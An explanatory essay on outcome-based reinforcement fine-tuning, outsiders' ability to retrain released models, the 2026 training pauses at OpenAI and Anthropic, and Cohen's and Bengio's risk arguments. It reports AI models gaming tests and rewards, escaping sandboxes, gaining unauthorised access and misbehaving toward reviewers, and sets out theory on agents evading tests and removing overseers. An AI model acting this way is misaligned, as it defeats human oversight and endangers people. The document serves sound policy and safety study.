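# Reinforcement fine-tuning of released models and the limits of training-objective restrictions

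## Outcome training, released models and the gap between them

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains an existing AI model by sampling its attempts at a task, scoring them and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into systems that write software, search the web or operate a computer for hours at a time. Some people who worry about such systems want developers to stop using outcome reward on long tasks. Outcome reward scores the final result of a task, whatever steps led to it. A rule or promise not to use it on long tasks is a training-objective limit.

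A limit on training objectives binds only the developer who accepts it. If that developer publishes the model, or sells a service that fine-tunes it, someone else can train it further with the reward that the developer left out. People disagree about whether such limits can do much good without release controls, which are conditions on publishing a model's weights or offering fine-tuning access. Much of the disagreement is over empirical questions about how much the added training achieves, what it costs and who would bother to do it.

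### Prediction and reward

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a fixed collection of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) that actually occurs. In symbols, pretraining looks for the weights θ that maximise the sum of log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The right answer at every position is whatever the human author wrote there. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) class this as behaviour cloning, which means the model learns by copying. Supervised fine-tuning continues the copying with a smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response.

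In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt instead of copying an example, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the attempt a numerical score. Nobody needs to know beforehand what a good attempt looks like, as long as the grader can recognise one.

In the older use of reinforcement learning on language models, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score, often from another model that imitates human preferences. Zhang and colleagues write the training goal as J(θ) = E[r(a)], the average score r of a response a written by the model with weights θ. The horizon T, the number of steps before the episode ends, is one.

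Training on long tasks puts the model in an environment, a simulated workplace with tools and a grader. The model acts, the environment returns something (a search result, an error message, a changed file), and the model acts again. One complete attempt is a rollout. The goal becomes

J(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over steps t = 0 to T − 1,

where s_t is the state of affairs at step t, a_t is the action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for a little less. The reward R can be a score for completing the task, a smaller score for progress at a particular step, or zero. Developers often combine the two kinds of score, as Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, notes. If a developer removes the scores for progress, pure outcome reward remains: zero at every step until the last, then one number for the whole rollout. With 200 actions in a rollout, 199 of them earn no score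 of their own. In the plainest algorithms, training raises or lowers the probability of all 200 together according to how the attempt came out.

### Agency as ability and tendency

Agency is the extent to which a system pursues a goal through many steps without guidance. The word covers both an ability and a tendency, and a model can have one without the other. For example, a model may be able to work through a two-hundred-step task but still stop at the first obstacle to ask its user what to do.

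Evaluators measure a model's ability with tasks whose results they can check, and report the share it solves or the length of task it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports task length, which it estimates as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. To measure tendency, evaluators put the model in a situation where it could carry on only by doing something nobody authorised, and count how often it does so.

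*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests, OpenAI's Astra model was better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less likely to go for targets outside its assigned task. To measure ability, OpenAI used 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra turned these flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. To measure tendency, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that were not part of the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models ran in a simulation without their usual safeguards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

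The honeypot figure also measures only one tendency, the readiness to go beyond the boundaries of an assigned task. A model that worked for thirty hours within those boundaries would score zero. Persistence is closer to what the word agency suggests, and OpenAI has described it in another of its models. Earlier models stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but the new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which it ran. Tests of tendency are the less mature of the two kinds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct that later occurred on real systems.

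### What a limit would forbid, and why anyone wants one

Outcome reward reinforces any behaviour that produces the rewarded result. If the task is to repair a faulty program and the grader only checks whether the program's tests pass, the model gets the same reward for editing the tests as for repairing the fault. Earning reward in a way that the task's designer did not intend is called reward hacking. When the attempt is a single answer, a person can read all of it and mark it down. When it runs to hundreds of actions, nobody reads them all, and unwanted steps are reinforced along with the rest. Those who favour limits fear that enough of this training produces a system with a general habit of persisting until it gets the reward, treating access restrictions and human objections as obstacles to overcome.

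Anthropic reported an experiment that bears on this fear in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe. The damage came from flawed environments, and Anthropic responded by repairing them. It also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the cheating. Supporters of a limit can answer that flaws get through even at a company that looks for them. A review in April 2026 found problems in more than 10% of the environments in Anthropic's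 production mix, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

A training-objective limit would still allow pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and feedback on single answers, but would forbid outcome reward for something like a day's unsupervised work. Some proposals go further and would ban building agents that plan over long periods. The boundary is hard to draft because the length of a horizon depends on what counts as an action. Zhang and colleagues treat a whole answer as one action, so a model that reasons through 10,000 tokens before answering a maths question has a horizon of one. Wolfe counts every token as an action, so the same training has 10,000 steps with an outcome reward at the end. A rule written in terms of "steps" would let the developer pick the convenient count. A limit on a rollout's working time or number of tool calls would be harder to evade.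 The wording on reward needs similar care, because a ban on pure outcome reward would allow any scheme that added a nominal score for progress along the way.

### The pauses of 2026

By the end of November 2026, no leading developer had publicly renounced long-horizon outcome training. The closest cases are temporary halts at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which followed security failures.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed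 on hold longer, until 28 August, while smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A further halt followed within weeks, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement as carried in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI described the new arrangements, which include offline training environments, on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

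Anthropic intervened earlier and for a different reason. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to game a reward for honesty by piling on caveats. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, because new environments were arriving faster than its staff could vet them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed with a new classifier to catch attempts to escape, but some environments were still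 waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

Both companies adjusted their rewards during these months. OpenAI worked on reward models that better detect unsafe behaviour, and Anthropic made every reward conform to an agreed specification. Neither announced a cap on task length, and both continued to score the result. The conditions for restarting concerned containment, monitoring and environment quality, all of which a developer can fix without changing the training objective.

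Anthropic's newest delay is further still from a training-objective limit, because it postpones pretraining, which such a limit would leave untouched. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out measures on 30 November to slow the company's own progress. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the next pretraining run moves from November to January at the earliest, and Anthropic must wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. In a passage of the essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

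### What outsiders can change

A company's internal pause covers only the training the company does itself, and what others can do to the model depends on how the company releases it.

| Form of release | What an outsider can change | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | All the parameters, by any training method, with any reward and over any horizon | Licence terms; no means of recalling a copy |
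| Fine-tuning access | A private copy of the model, by the methods that the service offers, using the outsider's own examples or tasks | The weights, the choice of methods, and the power to inspect jobs and withdraw access |
| Use through an interface only | Instructions, tools and surrounding software | The weights and all training of them |

"Released model" covers the first two rows, since in both an outsider can train the model further. A fine-tuning service that accepts only example outputs allows only supervised fine-tuning. One that also accepts tasks with a grader allows reinforcement fine-tuning, and its operator decides how long a rollout may run.

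Using a model through an interface does not change its parameters, but it still gives the customer some influence over how the model acts as an agent. Wolfe describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and an environment, and the customer can supply everything except the model. Good surrounding software can draw out abilities that the model gained from the developer's training. A customer can also record what a strong agent does and use the recordings for supervised fine-tuning of another model with open weights, a common way of teaching models to use tools.

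### An example

A developer can keep strictly to a training-objective limit and still release a model that another company trains past that limit. Suppose the developer pretrains a model by prediction, adds feedback on single answers and on tasks of a few minutes, and publishes the weights. A second company, which never agreed to the limit, downloads them. It collects several hundred software projects and sets jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day. Each rollout gets its own copy of a project, along with tools to edit and run code. When the model declares a job finished, a grader runs tests that the model has never seen and returns a reward of one if they pass and zero if they fail. The company repeats this many thousands of times, updating the weights as it goes. If the training succeeds, the company has a model that works through day-long jobs unattended, which the first developer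 had decided never to make.

ToRL, a project Wolfe describes, has already taken a small version of this step by applying outcome reward directly to pretrained models that had received no later training. The tasks were about 29,000 competition maths questions, with a tool for running code, and the reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of problems that the model tackled by writing code rose from 40% to 80%. A 7-billion-parameter model ended up 14.7 percentage points more accurate than a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. However, most of these runs allowed only one use of the code tool per question. A day of software work can take hundreds of tool uses, with a reward only after the last one.

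## How outsiders apply outcome training to a released model

A company that wants to train someone else's model for day-long jobs can follow a standard procedure. It chooses a model, builds environments and graders, has the model attempt each task several times, scores the attempts, adjusts the weights and repeats the process with the adjusted model. NVIDIA has published a beginner's guide to this loop for long-running agents. For agents that fail in long workflows with many tool calls, NVIDIA recommends reinforcement learning in an environment, with a reward for the whole rollout. A developer that accepted a training-objective limit would give up a method that NVIDIA recommends to other developers.

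### Models, environments and graders

The choice of model determines the starting ability and much of the cost. Many outsiders leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights that alters the model's calculations. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). NVIDIA estimates that a small adapter experiment on a model of about 1 to 8 billion parameters can start on a single modern GPU.

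Training on maths questions with checkable answers needs little more than a file of questions and answers. Training on long tasks needs an environment, which NVIDIA says has four components: the tasks, the software through which the model acts, a grader, and a record of what has changed so far. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave every rollout its own virtual machine and copy of the code so that one attempt could not disturb another, according to *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team. NVIDIA worked on a larger scale, training its own Nemotron 3 Super model with 21 graders, 37 datasets and about 1.2 million rollouts.

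The outsider writes the grader, which determines what the model will learn to pursue. NVIDIA advises starting with the simplest reward, one point for success and nothing otherwise, and adding partial credit only for real progress. Its example for a coding agent gives 0.1 for picking the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing some of the tests and 1.0 for finishing, and subtracts 1.0 for an unsafe action. If partial credit is too generous, the model may learn to meet the criteria for it rather than do the task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* instead leans towards scores that rise smoothly as answers improve.

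Cosine, which builds coding agents for businesses, mixed the two approaches when it trained a model through OpenAI. Code scored zero if it failed the correctness test, and code that passed could score higher for its style and for the agent having tested its own work. Zi and Hang call the strict first stage counterintuitive, since a model learns slowly when most attempts score nothing, but say it made the model put working code first. Cosine's scheme shows why a ban on pure outcome reward is hard to draft, because the score has several parts but none of them counts until the final result is right.

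Outsiders also run into reward hacking. Mako trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, using about 100 prompts. Early in training, the model began to pass the tests by calling existing library code, or by submitting kernels that did nothing or returned their input unchanged. Mako's staff read rollouts by hand, found seven kinds of cheating, tightened the grader against each, and added a tool that analyses the structure of the code. NVIDIA tells beginners to run a new grader on 50 to 100 outputs before training and compare the scores with their own judgement. This would catch crude faults but not tricks the model discovers later.

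### From scores to weights

Suppose the model makes k attempts at one task. The basic policy-gradient update ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions) is

θ ← θ + α · (1/k) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

As before, θ stands for the weights; α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each adjustment. The index i runs over the k attempts, and t runs over the tokens the model wrote in attempt i, which excludes text returned by tools. The symbol aᵢₜ is one such token, sᵢₜ is the model's context when it wrote that token, and p_θ is the probability the model gave it. The gradient ∇ log p_θ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. Aᵢ, the advantage, measures how much better attempt i did than expected. A positive advantage makes the whole attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so a single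 attempt cannot separate useful steps from useless ones. Training separates them only over many attempts, as steps that occur more often in successes than in failures become more likely.

Older methods train a second model to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, takes the average of the group instead:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

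where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the mean reward of the k attempts, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Training software usually adds a tiny constant to σ so that it never divides by zero. NVIDIA recommends GRPO as the default when a program can check success, because it has fewer moving parts.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a faulty program, and each attempt earns a reward of one if it passes all the hidden tests and zero otherwise. If one attempt passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

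| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Ran out of tool calls | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Repaired the fault | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 | Repaired the fault but broke another function | 0 | −0.58 |

Attempt 4 came close, but the update discourages it as strongly as attempt 1. If the grader gave it half a point for partial success, its advantage would rise to +0.30 and the update would mildly encourage it. If all four attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

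Full GRPO also limits the size of each change. The software compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops pushing once the ratio passes a cap. With a common cap of 20%, a token from attempt 3 that began at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push beyond 0.12. The original form of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. NVIDIA names two later variants. Dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO) changes which tasks the software samples, so that more of them provide a learning signal. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) works with whole sequences instead of single tokens, which steadies the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Most of the largest open-weight models are of this kind.

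### Why the model must sometimes succeed

This procedure cannot improve a model that never succeeds at a task, because there is no success to reinforce. OpenAI warns customers in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to its own service, that they cannot raise a model's success rate from 0% this way. A model that already gets the highest score cannot improve its score either.

If the model succeeds at a task with probability q, and its k attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With eight attempts, that is about 8% when q is 0.01 and about 61% when q is 0.11. When q is 0.01, training on 100 such tasks takes 800 rollouts, and the model learns nothing from about 92 of the tasks because it never succeeds at them. Raising the chance to 61% through more attempts alone would take about 93 attempts per task.

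Long tasks make low success rates more likely. If a task has 200 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 13% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in fewer than 2%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic for many tasks, but they illustrate how a small difference in the released model can determine whether it succeeds often enough for an outsider's training to start working. A developer who never trained on long tasks may release a model that succeeds too rarely.

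Outsiders can raise a model's starting success rate by beginning with shorter versions of the task and lengthening them as the model improves, or by giving partial credit. NVIDIA describes a common path that starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour, if the model needs it, and then moves to GRPO. Cosine instead kept its strict reward and paid for larger batches, so that each round of training contained some successes. The need for initial successes therefore makes outcome training on long tasks more expensive, but rules it out only when the success rate is exactly zero.

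### Who controls the training

An outsider can apply outcome training to a closed model through its developer's service, or to an open-weight model through a hosting company or by running public software on downloaded weights.

| | Who sets the reward | How long a task may run | What someone else screens | Who keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for closed models | The customer, through a grader | One response in the general service; many tool calls in the restricted agent programme | Training and test files, by an automated check | OpenAI |
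| Hosted training of open models | The customer | The customer decides, within the model's context window | Varies; Tinker's operator may monitor but need not | Usually the customer, who can take a copy |
| Public software on the user's own machines | The user | The user decides, within the limits of model and hardware | Nothing | The user |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It limits the length of a rollout because the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results must all fit inside it.

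### OpenAI's service and its closure

OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, in May 2025. Access was limited to verified organisations, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Customers supply a grader and up to 50,000 training prompts, and OpenAI runs the training and serves the finished model on its own systems. An automated check first screens the training and test files, which OpenAI says is for product safety. The model cannot call the customer's tools during training, so the general service cannot train agents, as Zi and Hang acknowledge.

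Agent RFT, short for agent reinforcement fine-tuning, removed that restriction for a small group. In *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025), OpenAI described a private beta for GPT-5 with "dozens of customers" and said it was adding custom tool calls and custom graders. While a model trained on OpenAI's machines, it sent tool calls to servers that the customer ran, and a grader on the customer's side could return any number as the reward. Zi and Hang say that OpenAI had never before let its models interact with the outside world during training. Besides Cognition, Cosine and Mako, they name customers in medical billing, finance and presentation software.

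A customer could set a maximum number of tool calls and penalise the model for exceeding it. Zi and Hang used a limit of ten in a demonstration on financial questions, and mention no limit set by OpenAI. Cosine's agent had more than 30 tools and, before training, sometimes took over 100 messages to finish a task. Customers chosen by OpenAI could therefore use outcome rewards on tasks of that length. Most of these customers wanted speed, and Cosine's longest runs largely disappeared after training.

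OpenAI's file screening offered limited protection because the tools and graders ran on customers' servers. OpenAI could still inspect the messages exchanged with those servers, and it knew which customers it had admitted. Its choice of customers was probably the stronger control.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026 and GPT-5 on 11 December, which would leave no model for reinforcement fine-tuning some weeks before the January cutoff. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI did not present the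 closure as a safety measure, and the notice covers only the self-serve platform, so private arrangements with selected customers remain possible.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, where in May 2026 reinforcement fine-tuning was generally available for o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a job pauses automatically when its training and grading costs reach $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. Microsoft also limits Python graders to two minutes of running time without network access. Neither the pause nor the grader limits cap the length of a rollout.

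### Hosted training of open models

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched its Tinker service in private beta in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes its basic commands, including one that samples text from the model and one that computes how to adjust the weights. The customer writes the training loop that calls these commands. The company supplies the chips, while the environment and the grader can run on the customer's own computers.

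Tinker opened to everyone on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from China's Moonshot AI that can make up to 300 tool calls in one task. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed about two dozen models in the autumn of 2026, including some from OpenAI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, at the longest context Tinker offers for each model.

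| Model | Total parameters | Context (tokens) | Reading input | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 256K | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 256K | 3.78 | 12.15 | 14.58 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | 594 billion | 256K | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 128K | 0.33 | 0.84 | 2.33 |
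| Qwen3.5-9B-Base (Alibaba) | 9 billion | 64K | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.46 |

Two of the listed models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, are base models with pretraining but no instruction tuning. Thinking Machines Lab recommends them to customers who want to do all the later training themselves. A customer could therefore use Tinker to apply outcome reward to a pure text predictor over rollouts of up to 64,000 tokens. This is one of the most direct ways an outsider could get around a limit on training objectives, although a base model's low starting success rate would make the training harder.

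Tinker's rules do not address task length or the type of reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, dated January 2026, ban illegal, fraudulent and harmful uses and forbid customers to develop competing products. They allow the company to monitor customers' use but do not require it to. The company can suspend customers who break the terms, but customers can download their fine-tuned models to run elsewhere, and suspension does not affect copies they have already downloaded. A separate *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, covers the weights that the company publishes. It prohibits uses such as building cyberweapons or attacking power grids but does not restrict the training method.

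Fireworks AI, which hosts open models for businesses, sells reinforcement fine-tuning for agents that work over many turns. Its November 2025 announcement, *Fireworks RFT*, offered this training for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The customer writes a function that scores each rollout from 0 to 1 and can run the rollouts in its own environment. Customers in regulated industries can keep their reward functions private and leave no training data on the platform afterwards, which also gives the host less to inspect. According to Fireworks AI, a research agent that Genspark trained this way made 33% more tool calls than before. Several of OpenAI's customers, by contrast, trained their agents to make fewer. The method can lengthen or shorten an agent's work, depending on what the customer rewards.

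### Public software

Anyone with downloaded weights and enough chips can run outcome training without a host. The best-known public packages include verl, which began at ByteDance; OpenRLHF; SkyRL, from a group at Berkeley; prime-rl, from the start-up Prime Intellect; and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. These packages mainly connect an inference program such as vLLM, which generates the rollouts quickly, to a training program such as Megatron, which computes the updates. The package then sends the new weights back to the inference program for the next round. NVIDIA's companion product NeMo Gym supplies the environments and coordinates the tool calls. Users can read and change all the code that determines how rewards become updates, so they could delete any limit on task length written into a package.

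The environments and graders are also easy to reuse with another model. When an audience member asked what happens to a fine-tuned model once a newer one comes out, Hang answered that the tools and graders should stay the same and only the model needs replacing. Fireworks AI promises the same for its evaluators. A company that loses access to one model or service would have to adapt its code to the next, but it would keep the tasks and the grader, on which Mako spent much of its effort.

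## The case that limits fail without controls on release

If any company with tasks and a grader can retrain a released model, a developer's promise not to use outcome reward on long tasks may be nearly worthless unless someone also controls release. This view draws on a 2024 proposal to outlaw building certain agents.

### A ban on agents that nobody can test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. In a podcast interview about the proposal, Center for AI Policy's *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called agents made by long-horizon reinforcement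 learning the central example. He added that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make those.

Cohen argued that a very advanced reinforcement learning agent is likely to be good at maximising its reward. To be sure of that reward indefinitely, it would have to remove anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch it off. The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally when uncertain, and can easily experiment with its own inputs. It also assumes that the agent cannot rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring it more reward, and that some route to taking control exists. Cohen did not claim that the chatbots of 2024 fitted this description. He called them reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones",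 whose strength came from imitating human text.

Regulators would normally want to test such a system, but CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, argues that tests cannot show that a sufficiently capable one is safe. If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, it may escape. If they simulate the opportunity, a capable enough agent may recognise the simulation and behave well until someone deploys it. Cohen expected simulated tests to work on weaker systems, perhaps for years, and then to fail on the first system that recognised them. Anthropic's pre-release checks in 2026 gave no warning of later misconduct on real systems, but this is weak support for the argument, because a test can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

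In their *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues also call for stringent controls on the resources needed to build these agents. They propose mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. The core proposal does not specify whether a pretrained model counts as one of these resources. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, found only one specific criterion in the article for identifying dangerous agents, the amount of computation used in training.

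The proposal already includes a form of release control if it counts pretrained models as a resource. If it counts only chips and computing time, an outsider can start with a downloaded model, for which someone else has done most of the computation, and may never use enough computing time to attract attention.

### The exemption for imitators

In the interview, Cohen suggested that the ban apply only to systems above a threshold of training computation set by governments. He did not commit to a number, but mentioned powers of ten with exponents in the twenties and thirties. He would also exempt "pure human imitations", however capable, because he believes they would not use their abilities for radically superhuman activities.

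Cohen's reason is that predicting a person may take more ability than the person needed to act. An imitator might do elaborate calculations to predict the next word of an essay whose author was hardly thinking, and still produce an essay of roughly human quality. But he conceded to the Center for AI Policy interviewer that someone might unlock an imitator's latent abilities by retraining it towards another objective. He was unsure how easy this would be, but called it "certainly plausible".

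The exemption and the concession are compatible as long as the developer keeps the imitator and doesn't change its objective. Retraining it could produce a long-term planning agent, which the proposed law would forbid anyone to build. Under this scheme, a developer could lawfully build and publish the most capable text predictor in the world, and the ban would then depend on detecting anyone who retrained a copy. Customers can already use Tinker to retrain base models, which are also text predictors, though much weaker than the systems Cohen has in mind.

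Cohen did support withholding some models. He defended SB 1047, a California bill on liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and said that developers should not publish open models that carry a substantial risk of such harm. He said that publishing them for study would be like releasing pathogens into the wild to study them. To extend this reasoning to imitators, a developer would have to judge a model by what it could become after retraining, for example by trying to retrain it before release.

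A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), makes the exemption harder to defend. It argues that training a model to imitate people does not limit it to human ability. Such a model learns from nearly everyone's writing instead of one person's, and it can use tools, search faster than people and run as many copies that exchange information quickly.

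The same paper proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The paper accepts that a user could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with other software, and feeding the results back in. This requires no retraining. The proposed defence is to have another instance of Scientist AI refuse any question or answer whose estimated probability of harm is too high, and the paper stresses that technical measures also need the support of legislation and treaties. If the weights were public, a user could run the model without the second instance.

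An earlier design of Cohen's, Boxed Myopic AI, has a similar weakness. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It therefore has no incentive to influence the world outside. But the room and the episode length are training choices, and someone who obtained the weights could continue training without either restriction.

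### Five premises

Together, these points support an argument with five premises.

1. The released model has abilities that outcome training can direct towards long-term goals.
2. Outsiders can afford that training.
3. At least one outsider will do it.
4. The resulting agent carries the risk that the limit was meant to avoid.
5. Nothing catches the agent or its training afterwards.

If all five hold, the limit changes who builds the dangerous agent, and perhaps when, but does not prevent it from being built. All five must hold for the same model and the same training. Evidence that a small model can be trained cheaply on maths questions, and that a dangerous agent can be trained at high cost, does not show that a dangerous agent can be trained cheaply.

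Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence and goal-directedness as separate properties, which gives a reason to believe that the released model has the necessary abilities. A model trained only to predict text has no preference among outcomes, but a user can describe a goal in the prompt and get what a person with that goal might have written. On this account, much of the ability is already present and outcome training directs it toward a goal. If long-horizon ability instead comes mostly from long-horizon training, an outsider would have to develop it in a model that at first fails at nearly every attempt. The developer's limit would then keep much of the ability out of the released model, and publishing the weights would carry much less risk.

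*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an "access effect" in which more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance as chips and algorithms improve. The necessary expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model without human help. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, the best score at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 was 23.2%, against 9.9% for a model from September 2025. By August, a system called Locus had reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus also produced versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that together beat its makers' own instruction-tuned release on the benchmark's tests. These results do not show that an AI system could train an agent for day-long jobs. If such training remains affordable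 only to a few large companies, governments could supervise those companies as they would the original developer, and release controls would add little.

The third premise holds if even one outsider does the training. If 1,000 outsiders could do it, and each independently had a 0.5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With ten such outsiders, it is about 5%. Real decisions are not independent, because outsiders face similar laws and prospects of profit, so even with many potential trainers, it is less certain that one will go ahead than this calculation suggests.

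The profit from retraining a predictor as an agent depends partly on whether agents are more useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a basic reason to think they are, since agents can plan towards goals over the long term, but it also notes that a predictor can plan how to use its own internal resources. If predictors were nearly as useful, most outsiders would have no commercial reason to retrain them, although Bengio and colleagues warn that some people might deploy dangerous agents out of malice or because they want AI to replace humanity. If nobody retrained them, the limit would hold even with the weights public.

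### Why staying close to the original may not help

An outsider retraining a released model can try to keep it safe by penalizing divergence from the original, as some training methods do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail when the original model only predicts how trustworthy people behave. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor cannot be sure what those people would do, so it must assign some probability to every simple course of action, including single-minded pursuit of reward. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

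The paper measures simplicity by K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x. Let U be the quantity that the agent maximises, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the best achievable. Once E happens, some policy will achieve more than v while diverging from the predictor by at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits,

where ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far and d is a small constant. Neither the content of the training data nor the length of time for which the agent will act appears in this bound. More data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated, and this happens extremely slowly. If U is simply the sum of rewards, K(U) is very small. So unless the cap on divergence is tight, an agent could stay within it, wait for something simple and new to happen, and then pursue reward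 by whatever means worked.

These theorems concern an idealised predictor. To check this in practice, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the released base model Mixtral-8x7B and found that it, too, left room for simple behaviour, which the training exploited. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and said current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

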